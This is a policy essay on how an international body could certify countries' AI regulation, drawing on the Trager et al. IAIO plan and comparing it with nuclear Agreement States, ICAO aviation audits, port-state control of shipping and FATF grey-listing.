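An AI body could copy a remedy from nuclear supply, the right to demand supplied goods back. If a country misuses material from an IAEA project and does not correct the breach, the IAEA's Board can call for the return of the material and equipment. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged suppliers to require a similar right of return if a country ended its safeguards agreement. However, a country that is leaving may refuse to hand anything over.

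Chips offer more options than uranium because their owners must keep replacing them. Suppose a country replaces a quarter of its chips each year. If it leaves, can't buy more, and its old chips last no longer than before, it will lose half its stock within two years and all of it within four. Members would have to agree not to sell what another member had refused to sell. Trager and colleagues point out that export-control groups already have such a policy. The body could also lease chips to members instead of selling them, or require chips that stop working without a regularly renewed digital licence. Either would act faster than waiting for hardware to age, but the licence would need to resist tampering by a government with plenty of time and skilled engineers.

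Models are much harder to recover. A government can copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and nobody can prove the government has deleted every copy. The copied model will fall behind newer ones commercially, but if it can help someone make a biological weapon, it will still be able to years later. The safest course is never to hand over the weights of dangerous models. The body could instead give members access through data centres in countries it trusts, and end that access when a member leaves.

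Like a trade ban, these measures would have much less force against the United States. Trager and colleagues warn that if a key state left, others could drop their trade restrictions one after another until the agreement became much weaker or collapsed. Christoph describes how countries would ratify and join his organisation's charter, but his treaty outline has no procedure for leaving. A government that wanted to leave would probably do so anyway, without a notice period or agreed rules about what it could take with it.

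## How would an international body certify a country's AI regulation?

Trager and colleagues have the most detailed plan for checking whether a country meets the conditions for joining and staying in a global AI body. Their International AI Organization (IAIO) would examine a country's laws and regulators, and leave the country to examine its own companies. Countries that passed could trade freely with each other in AI products and the chips needed to make them, while those that failed would lose that trade, a rule known as conditional market access. The plan is modeled on the UN agencies for civil aviation and shipping and on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which evaluates how well countries fight money laundering.

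The IAIO could not give orders to companies or governments. Participating countries would act on its findings through their own trade laws. Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, considers it an advantage that the plan does not need a treaty. The IAIO could be a private non-profit organisation, like the one that manages internet domain names. It would therefore have less formal authority than Congress had under the Articles of Confederation, and would rely on countries wanting access to each other's markets.

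### What each country would have to license

Governments would first agree minimum standards for the risks that worry all of them, mainly threats to public safety. The standards would be a floor, so a country could be stricter and keep its own policy on matters such as privacy. Each country would then write the standards into its law. Trager and colleagues sketch three kinds of licence:

- **Models.** Before a large training run, a company tells the national regulator what data, methods and chips it will use. The company or an outside tester assesses the risks, and the regulator checks that the run takes place on the declared chips. The regulator also controls access to the finished model and requires protection against copying.
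- **Companies.** A company that trains large models must show that its systems are secure and that it followed the rules on earlier models.
- **Data centres.** Operators must account for every advanced chip they buy, guard against cyberattacks and report customers who train frontier models. They may not serve unlicensed companies or projects.

A company that hid a training run from the regulator would still need a data centre, and the data centre's operator could lose its licence for helping. Trager and colleagues also propose new liability laws, because people harmed by AI can find it hard to sue under existing American law.

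In 2023 they expected the leading countries to introduce licensing, or something close to it, within a few years, but the United States and the EU have not. The California and New York laws on frontier models require no licence, and the EU's AI Act lets companies train general-purpose models without asking permission, so the United States and the EU would both fail an audit based on these three licences.

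The IAIO would also leave out AI that governments build under their direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues give three main reasons for starting with civilian AI: arms control is slow and often fails, civilian rules already look feasible, and private companies lead the field. In 2022 American companies invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with about $3 billion from the US government.

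This exclusion is a serious gap, because a government that expected a project to fail the civilian rules could move it into the defence ministry. Trager and colleagues reply that armed forces build on civilian technology, so civilian safety standards will influence military systems too. That may be true of standards for reliability, but they would do little to stop a government that wants a dangerous capability. A register of who owns advanced chips, which they suggest as an optional task for the IAIO, might at least show that a large number had gone somewhere the civilian regulator could not inspect.

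### How the 2023 thresholds compare with today's models

Trager and colleagues suggested, as example thresholds, that a model would need a licence if its training took more than 10^24 FLOP and a data centre would need one if it had more than 1,000 advanced chips.

The first figure, 10^24 FLOP, was low even in 2023. Belfield's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, is 20 times higher. California's 2025 law starts at 10^26 FLOP, 100 times higher than the first figure, and Stauffacher's proposed treaty starts between 10^26 and 10^27. A limit of 10^24 would therefore cover today's frontier models by a wide margin, along with many smaller models that California's law does not cover.

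The second figure is low too. If each chip ran at a full speed of 10^15 operations a second, 1,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. They would need more than nine years for the Canadian training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP described earlier. At Scher and colleagues' 2025 price, 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips would cost about $31 million, which a medium-sized company could easily afford.

Trager and colleagues meant the model threshold to change as training methods improved. They also suggested measuring a data centre by its total computing power instead of its number of chips, and watching for operators who split a cluster into pieces just below the limit. If the model threshold were 10^24 FLOP, far more small countries would have models to license and would need regulators who understood them.

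### What the auditors would look for

The IAIO would check whether a country had adopted the standards in law and whether its officials could reliably enforce them. Enforcement is harder to judge from documents. Trager and colleagues expect the IAIO to borrow from the FATF, which reviews countries' laws and also assesses countries against eleven practical outcomes. An auditor might pick some licence files at random and ask the regulator to show how it confirmed that a company had used the chips it declared.

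Companies and their governments would worry that audits could leak secrets. A foreign official who saw how a leading company trained its models could pass the method to a rival. Under the IAIO plan, only the national regulator would normally inspect the company. The international auditors would review the regulator's work, which should reveal much less about training methods.

This protection would make the auditors depend heavily on records that the regulator had chosen to keep, and a government shielding a favoured company could keep misleading ones. Tighter secrecy therefore makes the certificate less trustworthy, and rivals such as the United States and China would probably be the first to notice.

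Secrets could also leak while the IAIO was writing its standards. Suppose a company discovers a way to train models with a tenth of the computation. A model that used to need 10^25 FLOP now needs 10^24 and falls below the limit. To correct the limit, the IAIO would have to learn of the discovery, which the company's government might prefer to keep secret.

Trager and colleagues suggest several partial solutions. The IAIO could restrict sensitive information to a few staff and punish leaks, as the IAEA does with material from national intelligence services. A government could recommend a lower limit without explaining why, though other governments might then be less willing to adopt it. Regulators could also estimate efficiency without knowing the method, by comparing a model's test results with the computation used to train it. Trager and colleagues accept that some governments would still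 withhold information the IAIO needed.

### How the trade limits would work

Certified countries would refuse to import or sell AI products if any AI in the supply chain came from an uncertified country. They could also stop exporting chips, models and other inputs to uncertified countries. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, makes the import ban one of the standards that a country must meet and treats the export ban as a possible second one. As evidence that trade is an effective incentive, the full plan cites Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022), who found that treaties enforced through trade and finance were the most likely to achieve their aims.

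Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, but software crosses borders without passing through customs. Trager and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say export controls will have to evolve to deal with it. How much it matters depends on how people get the software.

A company that sells access to its model needs paying customers, so a government can order banks, app stores and business customers to stop dealing with it. A model that anyone can download for free is much harder to keep out. The government could punish large firms that built it into their products, but it could do little about private users.

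AI used in designing a product would be harder still to detect. Engineers might design a car's brake controller with the help of an uncertified model, and nothing in the car would reveal it. Certified and uncertified planks also look the same, so the Forest Stewardship Council certifies the firms that handle the wood along the supply chain. Manufacturers could similarly keep records of the models they used, though this would be expensive and the records would be easy to falsify. The limits would probably work best on chips and large commercial services, and they would do little about a dangerous model that had already spread.

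### Making enforcement a condition of certification

Harack distinguishes a basic and a strong version of the plan. In the basic version, each participating country decides for itself whether to restrict trade with uncertified countries. In the strong version, the IAIO certifies a country only if that country's law restricts such trade.

Suppose the IAIO has eleven members. The largest buys 40 per cent of the group's AI products, and each of the other ten buys 6 per cent. One of the smaller countries stops enforcing the standards and loses its certificate.

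In the basic version, every member would like the offender punished, but each would lose sales by punishing it. Each therefore has a reason to free-ride by leaving the job to the others, just as the American states under the Articles of Confederation left each other to fill the common treasury.

In the strong version, a member that goes on trading with the offender breaks a condition of its own certificate. It would keep a market worth 6 per cent of the total but risk losing the other nine markets, together worth 88 per cent, so enforcing the rule is the cheaper choice. Trager and colleagues point out that members now have to act together to avoid enforcement rather than to achieve it.

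If the largest country leaves, each of the ten others can stay and keep access to nine markets worth 54 per cent, or follow it and gain access to its 40 per cent, so staying is still better. But if two of them follow it anyway, perhaps because they are close allies, each of the remaining eight would keep access to only 42 per cent by staying and would have access to 52 per cent by leaving. All eight then have a reason to leave, and that reason gets stronger as more of them do.

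Real governments would also consider safety, alliances and other trade, so nobody could predict the tipping point this precisely. The cascade that Trager and colleagues warn of might leave the remaining members with the basic version at best.

Trager and colleagues think the strong version would take more political will to launch, although it has worked in parts of shipping regulation. The United States makes the launch harder because, without a licensing law, it would start outside the group, and members would have to shut out one of the world's largest AI markets from the first day. They could avoid this by accepting American rules as good enough, but then the minimum standard would be whatever the United States already does.

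### Would trade law allow the limits?

A country that lost its AI markets could complain to the WTO. Trager and colleagues think the WTO would probably allow the trade restrictions, though they call it debatable whether trade law covers AI. WTO agreements let governments restrict trade to protect life or health, as long as the restriction is not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade also encourages governments to base their product rules on international standards, which the IAIO would supply.

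There are also exceptions for a government's essential security interests. The exception for goods mainly concerns nuclear material, arms supplies, and war or other international emergencies, so a panel might not accept it for a ban on office software.

A government that relied on the health exception would have to show that its limits were necessary. WTO panels consider how important the goal is, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues believe the danger from AI easily makes the goal important enough. They think effective limits would probably pass the whole test, but the answer would depend on the details.

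The search for a less restrictive alternative could cause the most trouble. Because the IAIO certifies countries rather than companies, a careful company would lose its foreign customers if its government regulated badly. That government could argue that importers should inspect the company's models instead.

The United States lost a similar case in 1998 over its ban on shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. The WTO's Appellate Body objected, among other things, that the ban shut out shrimp caught by the same turtle-safe methods that American boats used. The United States made its rules more flexible and won a later challenge from Malaysia in 2001. The IAIO's members could likewise admit products from a company in an uncertified country if the company accepted international inspection. That would strengthen their legal case but ease the pressure on the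 company's government.

### How American agencies approve state programmes

Federal agencies in the United States have long approved regulation by the states, though Trager and colleagues do not compare the IAIO with American federalism. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves state regulation of radioactive materials used in hospitals, universities and industry. A 1959 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act lets a state sign an agreement to take over licensing, inspection and enforcement. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Agreement States* explains that the commission keeps control of nuclear reactors and fuel plants in every state.

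Indiana became the 41st Agreement State on 24 September 2026, according to the NRC's *Indiana Becomes 41st Agreement State, Takes Over Radioactive Materials Oversight* (2026). The NRC's chair said at a public meeting in 2026 that these states oversee nearly 15,000 licences, about 90 per cent of the active ones.

The assessment in NRC's *State of Indiana* (2026) resembles the audit that the IAIO would need. Federal staff compared Indiana's programme with 28 criteria covering its laws, staff, inspections and enforcement. Indiana would have the equivalent of four full-time professionals for 213 licences, and they had already accompanied federal inspectors on visits. Some of its rules did not fully match the federal ones, but the NRC's staff accepted Indiana's promise to correct them when it next revised its regulations.

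After approval, a team of federal staff and officials from other states reviews each programme about every four years. Similar teams review the NRC's own work by the same criteria. A weak programme can face closer monitoring, then probation, suspension or termination. Under the U.S. Code, the NRC can end an agreement on its own initiative, after giving the state notice and a chance for a hearing, if public safety requires it or the state has broken the terms.

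Georgia shows how a state can recover. Auditors found too few staff in 2008 and weaknesses in training later, according to GPB's *Feds Put Georgia Inspectors On Probation*. The NRC first monitored the programme more closely, then in 2013 made it the first to be put on probation. A year later, after another review, the NRC lifted the probation but kept Georgia under heightened oversight. The NRC's *Georgia Agreement State Program* (2014) gives this sequence.

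Idaho gave its regulatory powers back to the NRC on 26 April 1991, at the governor's request. *Reassertion of Regulatory Authority in the State of Idaho* (Denton, 1991) describes a state programme with one health physicist left to oversee about 130 licences, and 50 to 60 overdue inspections. The governor calculated that an adequate state programme would have to charge licence holders an average of about $1,175 each, while the NRC was charging about $531. The state licences stayed in force as federal ones, so no hospital or company went unregulated.

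The Clean Air Act uses a different kind of approval. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on air pollution, and each state writes a plan for meeting them. Once the EPA approves a plan, federal officials can enforce it too. If a state doesn't submit an adequate plan, the EPA can impose sanctions and write a federal plan for that state.

This system has been slow. The EPA (2025) counted 685 state plans waiting for a decision when President Biden left office in January 2025, of which 322 were overdue. Inside EPA's *EPA Facing Stubborn Backlog Of State Air Plans Amid Staffing, Budget Cuts* (2025) reported that the backlog was still large that October. In June 2026, the EPA (2026) announced decisions on 13 revisions from Oklahoma, the oldest submitted in 2002.

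A federal takeover can also fail. In 2023 the EPA rejected plans from 21 states on pollution that drifts into neighbouring states and imposed a federal plan, which the Supreme Court suspended in June 2024. Other courts threw out the rejections of Kentucky's and Mississippi's plans. Under President Trump, the EPA has said that the federal plan treated states unfairly and has proposed to approve some state plans.

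| | Agreement States | Clean Air Act plans | IAIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the centre approves | A state's laws, staff and procedures | A state's plan for meeting air standards | A country's laws and ability to enforce them |
| What happens after a failure | Probation, suspension or termination | Sanctions and a federal plan | Loss of the certificate and of trade |
| Who regulates companies after a takeover or loss of approval | NRC | EPA, alongside the state | The same national regulator |

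The biggest difference, shown in the last row, is whether the higher body can take over a regulator's work. When Idaho could no longer regulate its companies itself, the NRC already had inspectors and the legal power to regulate them. The IAIO could withdraw a country's certificate, but it could not replace the country's regulator without the government's consent. A dangerous training run might then continue even as the country lost its trade.

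The EPA's experience also suggests that the IAIO would need deadlines and an independent appeal process. A state usually keeps its old air plan while it waits for a decision on a new one, but a country waiting for its first AI certificate would be shut out of the market, so a long delay could do as much damage as a refusal. The IAIO could give temporary certificates to countries with minor gaps, as the NRC in effect did with Indiana. An appeal panel would help if a change of leadership, rather than a change in the evidence, decided who passed.

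### A country with good laws but no capable inspectors

Suppose a small country has copied the IAIO's standards into its law. The country has one company that trains models with about 5 × 10^24 FLOP and one data centre with 4,000 chips, so both need licences under the 2023 thresholds. Its licensing office employs six lawyers and no engineers.

The country applies for a certificate. The auditors find nothing wrong with its laws, but the company's file contains a risk assessment that nobody has tested. The office also can't tell whether the company trained its last model on the chips it declared. The IAIO refuses the certificate. Certified countries stop buying the company's products, and the data centre can't get new chips from them.

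Hiring a team of engineers could take years, so the government asks the IAIO to monitor its companies, which the plan allows. Parliament gives the IAIO's inspectors the right to enter the data centre and see the company's records. It also requires the licensing office to act on their reports within 30 days. This requirement is essential because the country still imposes the penalties, and Trager and colleagues insist that it do so promptly.

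The inspectors find that the data centre has rented chips to an unlicensed firm. The office fines the operator and makes it end the contract. When the country reapplies, the auditors can see competent inspections and a real penalty, and the IAIO grants the certificate. The country could later train its own engineers and take over the inspections.

Sharing inspectors should also save money, much as the NRC could regulate Idaho's licence holders more cheaply than the state could. It may also reassure trading partners. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared the agency's inspections to those of a lift company, which he said might be more convincing than a sign from the building's owner.

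Under this arrangement, the IAIO would be certifying a system that depended on its own inspectors, so it might be reluctant to find fault with their work. Mixed review teams like those that assess the NRC would help, because officials from other countries would judge the IAIO's inspectors by the same criteria they apply to national regulators.

Protection for secrets would also weaken if an American company rented the data centre to train a frontier model, because international inspectors would then be inside a building that held the company's most valuable information. The US government might tell the company to train elsewhere, which would hurt countries that hope to earn money by hosting foreign AI companies. The American regulator could instead inspect the company at the data centre, but Trager and colleagues warn that countries would probably find such inspections abroad controversial,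 and that the inspections could make the IAIO's own certificate less valuable.

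## Has certifying countries worked in aviation, shipping and finance?

Nobody has tried the IAIO, but the three systems Trager and colleagues modeled it on have long records. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and the FATF all judge how well governments supervise their own companies. None can punish a country that fails. They leave that to other governments, port officials and banks, which have their own reasons for acting or holding back.

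| | Aviation | Shipping | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | ICAO; the United States makes its own assessments | IMO auditors check governments; port officials inspect ships | The FATF and its regional partners |
| What the public can see | Each country's scores and most serious failings | Records of detained ships; few IMO audit results | Evaluation reports, the grey list and the black list |
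| Who punishes | Countries that the airlines want to fly to | Countries whose ports the ships visit | Banks and investors; governments in the worst cases |

### How ICAO audits governments

ICAO, a UN agency, audits the national authorities that supervise aviation, not airlines. Its auditors use a standard list of questions, and the edition used from 2022 to 2024 had 790. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions for which its evidence satisfies the auditors. If 700 questions apply and the country passes 480, it scores 68.6 per cent, which is close to the world average.

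Some questions are about what a government has set up, such as aviation laws and a regulator with trained staff. Others are about how officials license airlines, inspect them afterwards and deal with the problems they find.

Anyone can compare countries online in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*. Governments agree to this publication when they sign up for safety audits, as ICAO explains, but security audits stay confidential because a list of weaknesses could help an attacker. An AI body would similarly need to publish safety audits and keep security audits confidential, since a public report on a data centre's poor defences would help anyone trying to steal a model.

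The most serious finding, a Significant Safety Concern, means that a government lets an airline, airport or other operator keep using its licence even though the operator falls short of minimum standards, creating an immediate risk. ICAO gives the details to all its members and publicly flags a country that does not correct the problem quickly. ICAO identified eleven of these concerns between 2022 and 2024 (ICAO, 2025). At the end of 2024, nine were still open in six countries: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe.

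### How the United States enforces ICAO's standards

The United States can close an air route, a power ICAO lacks. After a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990, the American aviation regulator, the FAA, began checking whether other countries' regulators followed ICAO's standards. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the ratings apply to countries, not individual airlines. A country that meets the standards gets Category 1. If it falls short, it gets Category 2, and its airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones or enter new code-shares, in which one airline sells seats on another's flights.

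In 2024 the FAA had 78 countries in Category 1 (pass) and five in Category 2 (fail), according to Broderick's *FAA Eyes Changes To Foreign Civil Aviation Authority Audit Program*. The FAA makes its own assessments, so a country can satisfy ICAO and still fail the FAA's assessment, as Thailand did for more than seven years.

### Thailand's downgrade and recovery

CAAT's *How Thailand lifts the red flag status* (2017), a timeline from the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand, gives most of the early dates.

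- **January 2015:** ICAO's auditors found 33 Significant Safety Concerns. In March ICAO gave Thailand 90 days to fix them, according to JURIST's *Thailand aviation safety measures fall below UN agency standard* (2015).
- **18 June 2015:** ICAO put a red flag beside Thailand's name on its website.
- **1 October 2015:** The government replaced its old aviation department with CAAT, a new regulator.
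- **1 December 2015:** The FAA moved Thailand to Category 2. Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025) gives the reasons as too few technical officers and problems with certification for carrying hazardous goods.
- **September 2016:** CAAT began to recertify every Thai airline that flew abroad, with help from a subsidiary of the British regulator. A year later, nine had new certificates and the rest had to stop their international flights.
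- **6 October 2017:** ICAO lifted the red flag.
- **22 April 2025:** The FAA restored Category 1 after Thailand had corrected 36 further problems, as CAAT's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025) describes.

The American penalty had little effect on Thai airlines at first, because Thai Airways, the only one that served the United States, had ended its last flights there five weeks earlier to save money. That spring, Japan and South Korea had also stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Bangkok Post's *FAA downgrades Thai aviation* warned that the EU might follow the FAA, as it had when it banned Indonesia's airlines, but the EU did not ban Thailand's. ICAO's public finding let several governments pressure Thailand without first negotiating a joint response.

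Mexico recovered much faster from its own American downgrade, which lasted from May 2021 to September 2023. The United States is the main foreign market for Mexican airlines, so they had far more to lose than Thai Airways did. Russian airlines, by contrast, had little left to lose when ICAO flagged Russia in 2022, after the country had moved hundreds of leased foreign aircraft onto its own register. Sanctions over the war in Ukraine had already barred the airlines from Western airspace.

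### Do the audits make flying safer?

Countries that follow ICAO's standards more closely tend to have fewer airline deaths. In *International standardization compliance in aviation*, Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015) used negative binomial regression, a method suited to counts of rare events, and found that countries' compliance was related to their airline fatality rates, though these rates also varied with GDP and population. In an earlier thesis, Spence (2013) found that the link held regardless of a country's wealth or the size of its airline industry.

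These studies do not show that audits cause the improvement, because a government with good engineers and honest inspectors will probably score well on an audit, and its airlines would probably be safe without one. ICAO also cites the long fall in fatal accidents. Its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* compares the actual number with a projection based on the lowest accident rate between 1975 and 1999, the year the audits began. The actual number is much lower, but aircraft and navigation equipment also improved, and ICAO gives the audits only part of the credit.

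The scores are better evidence of how governments respond to audits. Between 2014 and 2024, the average for 159 countries rose from 62.5 to 68.7 per cent. The five elements that cover laws, staff and guidance rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points, while the three that cover licensing, inspections and fixing problems rose by only about 3.7. Governments seem to find it easier to write rules and hire people than to make airlines obey. When ICAO audited countries again, 50 scores rose by an average of 21 points, but 39 fell by an average of 15.

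A higher score can partly reflect better preparation for the audit. Thailand's rose from 61.6 to 88 per cent in a 2025 audit. In a paper for other regulators, Thailand (2026) describes making an evidence folder for each question, holding mock interviews and running a command centre to find documents for the auditors. Much of this is good administration, and Thailand had made real reforms. But a regulator could use the same methods to look more capable than it is. The score and the red flag also measure different things. When ICAO lifted the flag in 2017, Thailand's score was only 41 per cent, according to Asian Aviation's *CAAT*. The country had fixed its most dangerous failings but still had hundreds of lesser ones.

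### Flags of convenience

Shipowners can choose their regulator, a problem that aviation mostly avoids. Every merchant ship sails under the flag of the country that registers it, and that country must check its safety and its crew. A Greek owner can register a tanker in Liberia to pay less tax, hire cheaper crews or reveal less about who owns it. Critics call such registers flags of convenience. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than two-fifths of the world's merchant fleet by carrying capacity, though few of the owners live there. Belfield's "compute havens" would give AI companies a similar choice.

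The IMO, the UN's shipping agency, made its audits compulsory in 2016 and aims to visit each member about every seven years. Auditors check whether the government has put the main safety and pollution treaties into law and supervises its ships. They do not give a score, and the public sees few of the results. Trager and colleagues describe the IMO as a clearinghouse for information that its members use in their own enforcement.

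Port inspectors enforce the shipping treaties. They can board a foreign ship, list its faults and detain it until the owner fixes the serious ones. They apply the treaties even to ships from countries that never ratified them, so a country cannot exempt its fleet by staying out. Since 1982 a group of mostly European maritime authorities has shared its inspection results under an agreement called the Paris Memorandum.

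For many years the group used those results to put each flag on a white, grey or black list. It started from an expected detention rate of 7 per cent and allowed a margin for chance. A flag whose ships were inspected 1,000 times over three years went on the black list if there were 84 or more detentions, and on the white list if there were 56 or fewer. Ships from black-listed flags faced more inspections, and a ship that was detained repeatedly could be banned from the region's ports. A ship could count as low-risk only if its flag was on the white list and had gone through an IMO audit.

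Flags of convenience vary widely in their detention records. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have spent years on the white list, while smaller open registers such as those of Comoros, Togo and Cameroon have been on the black list. A large register earns fees from owners who want quick entry to European ports, so it has a commercial reason to turn away bad ships. Inspections also seem to improve ships. Using Swedish data, Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008) found in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* that ships had roughly 60 per cent fewer faults at the next inspection.

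Overall progress is less clear. Inspectors under the Paris Memorandum detained about 3 per cent of the ships they inspected in 2019 and about 4 per cent in 2022 and 2023. They look for risky ships, so the increase may partly reflect better targeting.

Some owners avoid strict ports altogether. Since 2022 a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers has carried Russian oil to buyers outside the Western sanctions. These ships change flags often, and some of their owners claim registration in registers that do not exist. Port inspections have little effect on ships that can operate profitably without visiting the ports that inspect them.

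Importing countries may also hesitate to punish a country they need. The IMO keeps a white list of countries that train and certify seafarers properly, and the Philippines, one of the largest suppliers of crews, has long been on it. But in 2006 European inspectors began reporting serious gaps in its training. After years of warnings, the European Commission decided in March 2023 to keep recognising Philippine certificates. About 50,000 Filipino officers worked on European ships, and their employers would have struggled to replace them. The threat of losing recognition did lead the Philippines to reform its training, but this took 17 years.

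### The FATF's lists

The G7 founded the FATF in 1989. It has about 40 members, and its regional partners extend its standards to more than 200 countries and territories. Its 40 recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing are not legally binding. In a mutual evaluation, officials from other countries study a country's laws, visit it and publish a report.

Evaluators give each country two sets of ratings. One covers whether its laws and institutions match the 40 recommendations. The other covers eleven outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers, courts confiscate criminals' money and officials can find out who really owns a company. In the evaluations that began in 2013, a country rated "low" on six of the eleven outcomes went into a special review even if its laws were good.

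If the country does not improve during the review, the FATF can put it on the grey list and agree a plan of reforms with it. The FATF keeps its black list for the worst cases, such as Iran and North Korea, and asks governments to take measures against them. Grey-listing brings no official penalty, but banks may ask more questions about payments from the country, charge more for them or stop handling them.

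In an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP, or $3.8 billion for an economy of $50 billion. Foreign direct investment alone fell by about 3 per cent of GDP. They used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, and used machine learning to select which of many economic and political differences between countries to control for.

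The estimate is somewhat uncertain, because corruption or political trouble could both put a country on the list and drive investors away, and the method can adjust only for differences that appear in the data. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) found a smaller effect on a different measure. Grey-listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer cross-border payments, and the number they sent did not change.

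The threat seems to change laws. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listed countries were more likely than others to make terrorist financing a crime in the way the FATF wanted. According to the FATF, 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and institutions by 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012.

### Compliance on paper

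Critics say many of these laws make little difference, and the FATF's own results partly support this view. In the same 2022 review, 52 per cent of the countries assessed had the laws they needed to identify the real owners of companies, but only 9 per cent were identifying them effectively.

For their book *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies for clients check who the customer is, as international rules require. They posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. Nearly half of those that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for none. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States, perhaps because the havens had been under more pressure from the FATF and others.

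The second criticism is that politics influences the lists. The FATF decides by consensus among its members, and they have never grey-listed the United States, although evaluators in 2016 gave the country the lowest rating for identifying company owners. Congress then passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, and in March 2024 the FATF raised the rating for American rules. A year later the Treasury Department exempted American companies from the requirement. India's foreign minister said in 2021 that his government's efforts had helped keep Pakistan on the grey list. Pakistan did have serious weaknesses, and it came off the list in 2022 after completing two reform plans, but remarks like the minister's make it easier for a listed government to dismiss the findings as a rival's work.

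### Which treaties achieve their aims?

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties and combined the results of the 82 most reliable. Treaties on trade and finance consistently worked, but most of those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed able to improve results in those fields.

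The review only partly supports the IAIO's reliance on trade. The successful treaties were about trade or finance, and governments often sign those because they expect to gain from them directly. An AI safety agreement would have a different purpose, even if its members enforced it with trade limits, so it would belong with the treaties that usually fail unless something makes countries comply. The review's finding on enforcement is therefore more relevant to the IAIO than its finding on trade and finance treaties.

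### Does AI meet the conditions that made certification work?

Certification has been most effective where companies must pass through a place that a strict government or bank controls. Aircraft have to land, most ships must enter well-policed ports, and most dollar payments go through banks that answer to American regulators. Advanced chips nearly meet this condition, but AI software does not. If enough countries bought from uncertified developers, those developers could survive as the shadow fleet has.

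Aviation regulators also broadly agree about what makes an airline safe. Their standards draw on decades of accident investigations, and crashes are hard to hide. Governments have no comparable agreement about which tests show that a frontier model is safe. An AI auditor could confirm that a regulator had required a test, but might not know whether passing it showed that the model was safe. AI standards would also need to change faster than aviation standards. ICAO replaced its 2020 audit questions with a 2024 edition, then gave countries more than eight months before using the new questions. AI companies can train several new models in that time.

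Rivalry is a bigger obstacle. A government gains no advantage over its competitors by letting its airlines crash, but it might think it gains one by letting a company train powerful models with few checks. Governments may also be less willing to accept new obligations than they were when they founded ICAO near the end of the Second World War. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) observes that formal treaties were more likely to succeed at that time.

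An AI body could more easily copy the help that ICAO's members give each other. British, Japanese and French officials worked with Thailand's new regulator, and a failing country needs such help to do more than rewrite its laws. The body could also publish separate ratings for countries' laws and results, as the FATF does, and use undercover customers to check the ratings.

The hardest condition to meet is having a strong enforcer that does not itself need much policing. The United States can punish a country with unsafe airlines because its own regulator is among the most capable and other countries want access to its market. In AI it would be the strongest potential enforcer, but it is also home to many of the companies that most need supervision. The FATF's leniency towards the United States suggests that an AI body would struggle to refuse it a certificate. Certification is more likely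 to work on countries that import chips and host data centres, where it could at least stop AI companies from relocating to avoid regulation, as shipowners do by registering ships under flags of convenience.

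## How would votes be shared among unequal countries?

A global AI body's voting rules would partly determine whether it could refuse the United States a certificate. If each of 190 countries had one vote, the United States and China would together hold about 1 per cent of the votes in a body that mostly regulated their companies, and neither would be likely to join. If votes were allocated by computing power, those two could decide almost everything, and the other 188 would have little reason to obey rules they had no real part in making. Some proposals openly favour the leading AI countries. Guerreschi would give the AI superpowers extra voting weight, and Christoph would reserve seats for them on his executive council.

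### The cost of deciding and the risk of losing

International organisations mostly choose among four voting rules.

- **Unanimity:** every member must agree, so each has a veto. NATO works this way.
- **Simple majority:** more than half of the votes is enough, and each country usually has one.
- **Supermajority:** a measure needs a larger share, such as two-thirds or three-quarters.
- **Weighted voting:** countries have unequal votes, which a body can combine with a simple majority or a supermajority.

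A higher voting threshold makes decisions harder to reach but reduces each country's risk of being outvoted, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review by a research organisation. In a body of 100 countries with equal votes, the sponsors of a measure can ignore 49 governments under a simple majority. A three-quarters rule reduces that number to 25 but requires them to persuade 24 more governments. Under unanimity, even the smallest country can hold out for a concession.

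Both problems would be serious for AI, because the rules would need frequent changes and a government that lost a vote on training limits might have to restrain its country's most valuable companies.

Governments that give up a veto often want to be able to leave easily instead. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* reports exit clauses in 57 per cent of charters that use majority voting with one vote per country, and in 41 per cent of those that require unanimity. Governments joining an AI body without vetoes might therefore demand a short notice period for withdrawal, like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty that North Korea used.

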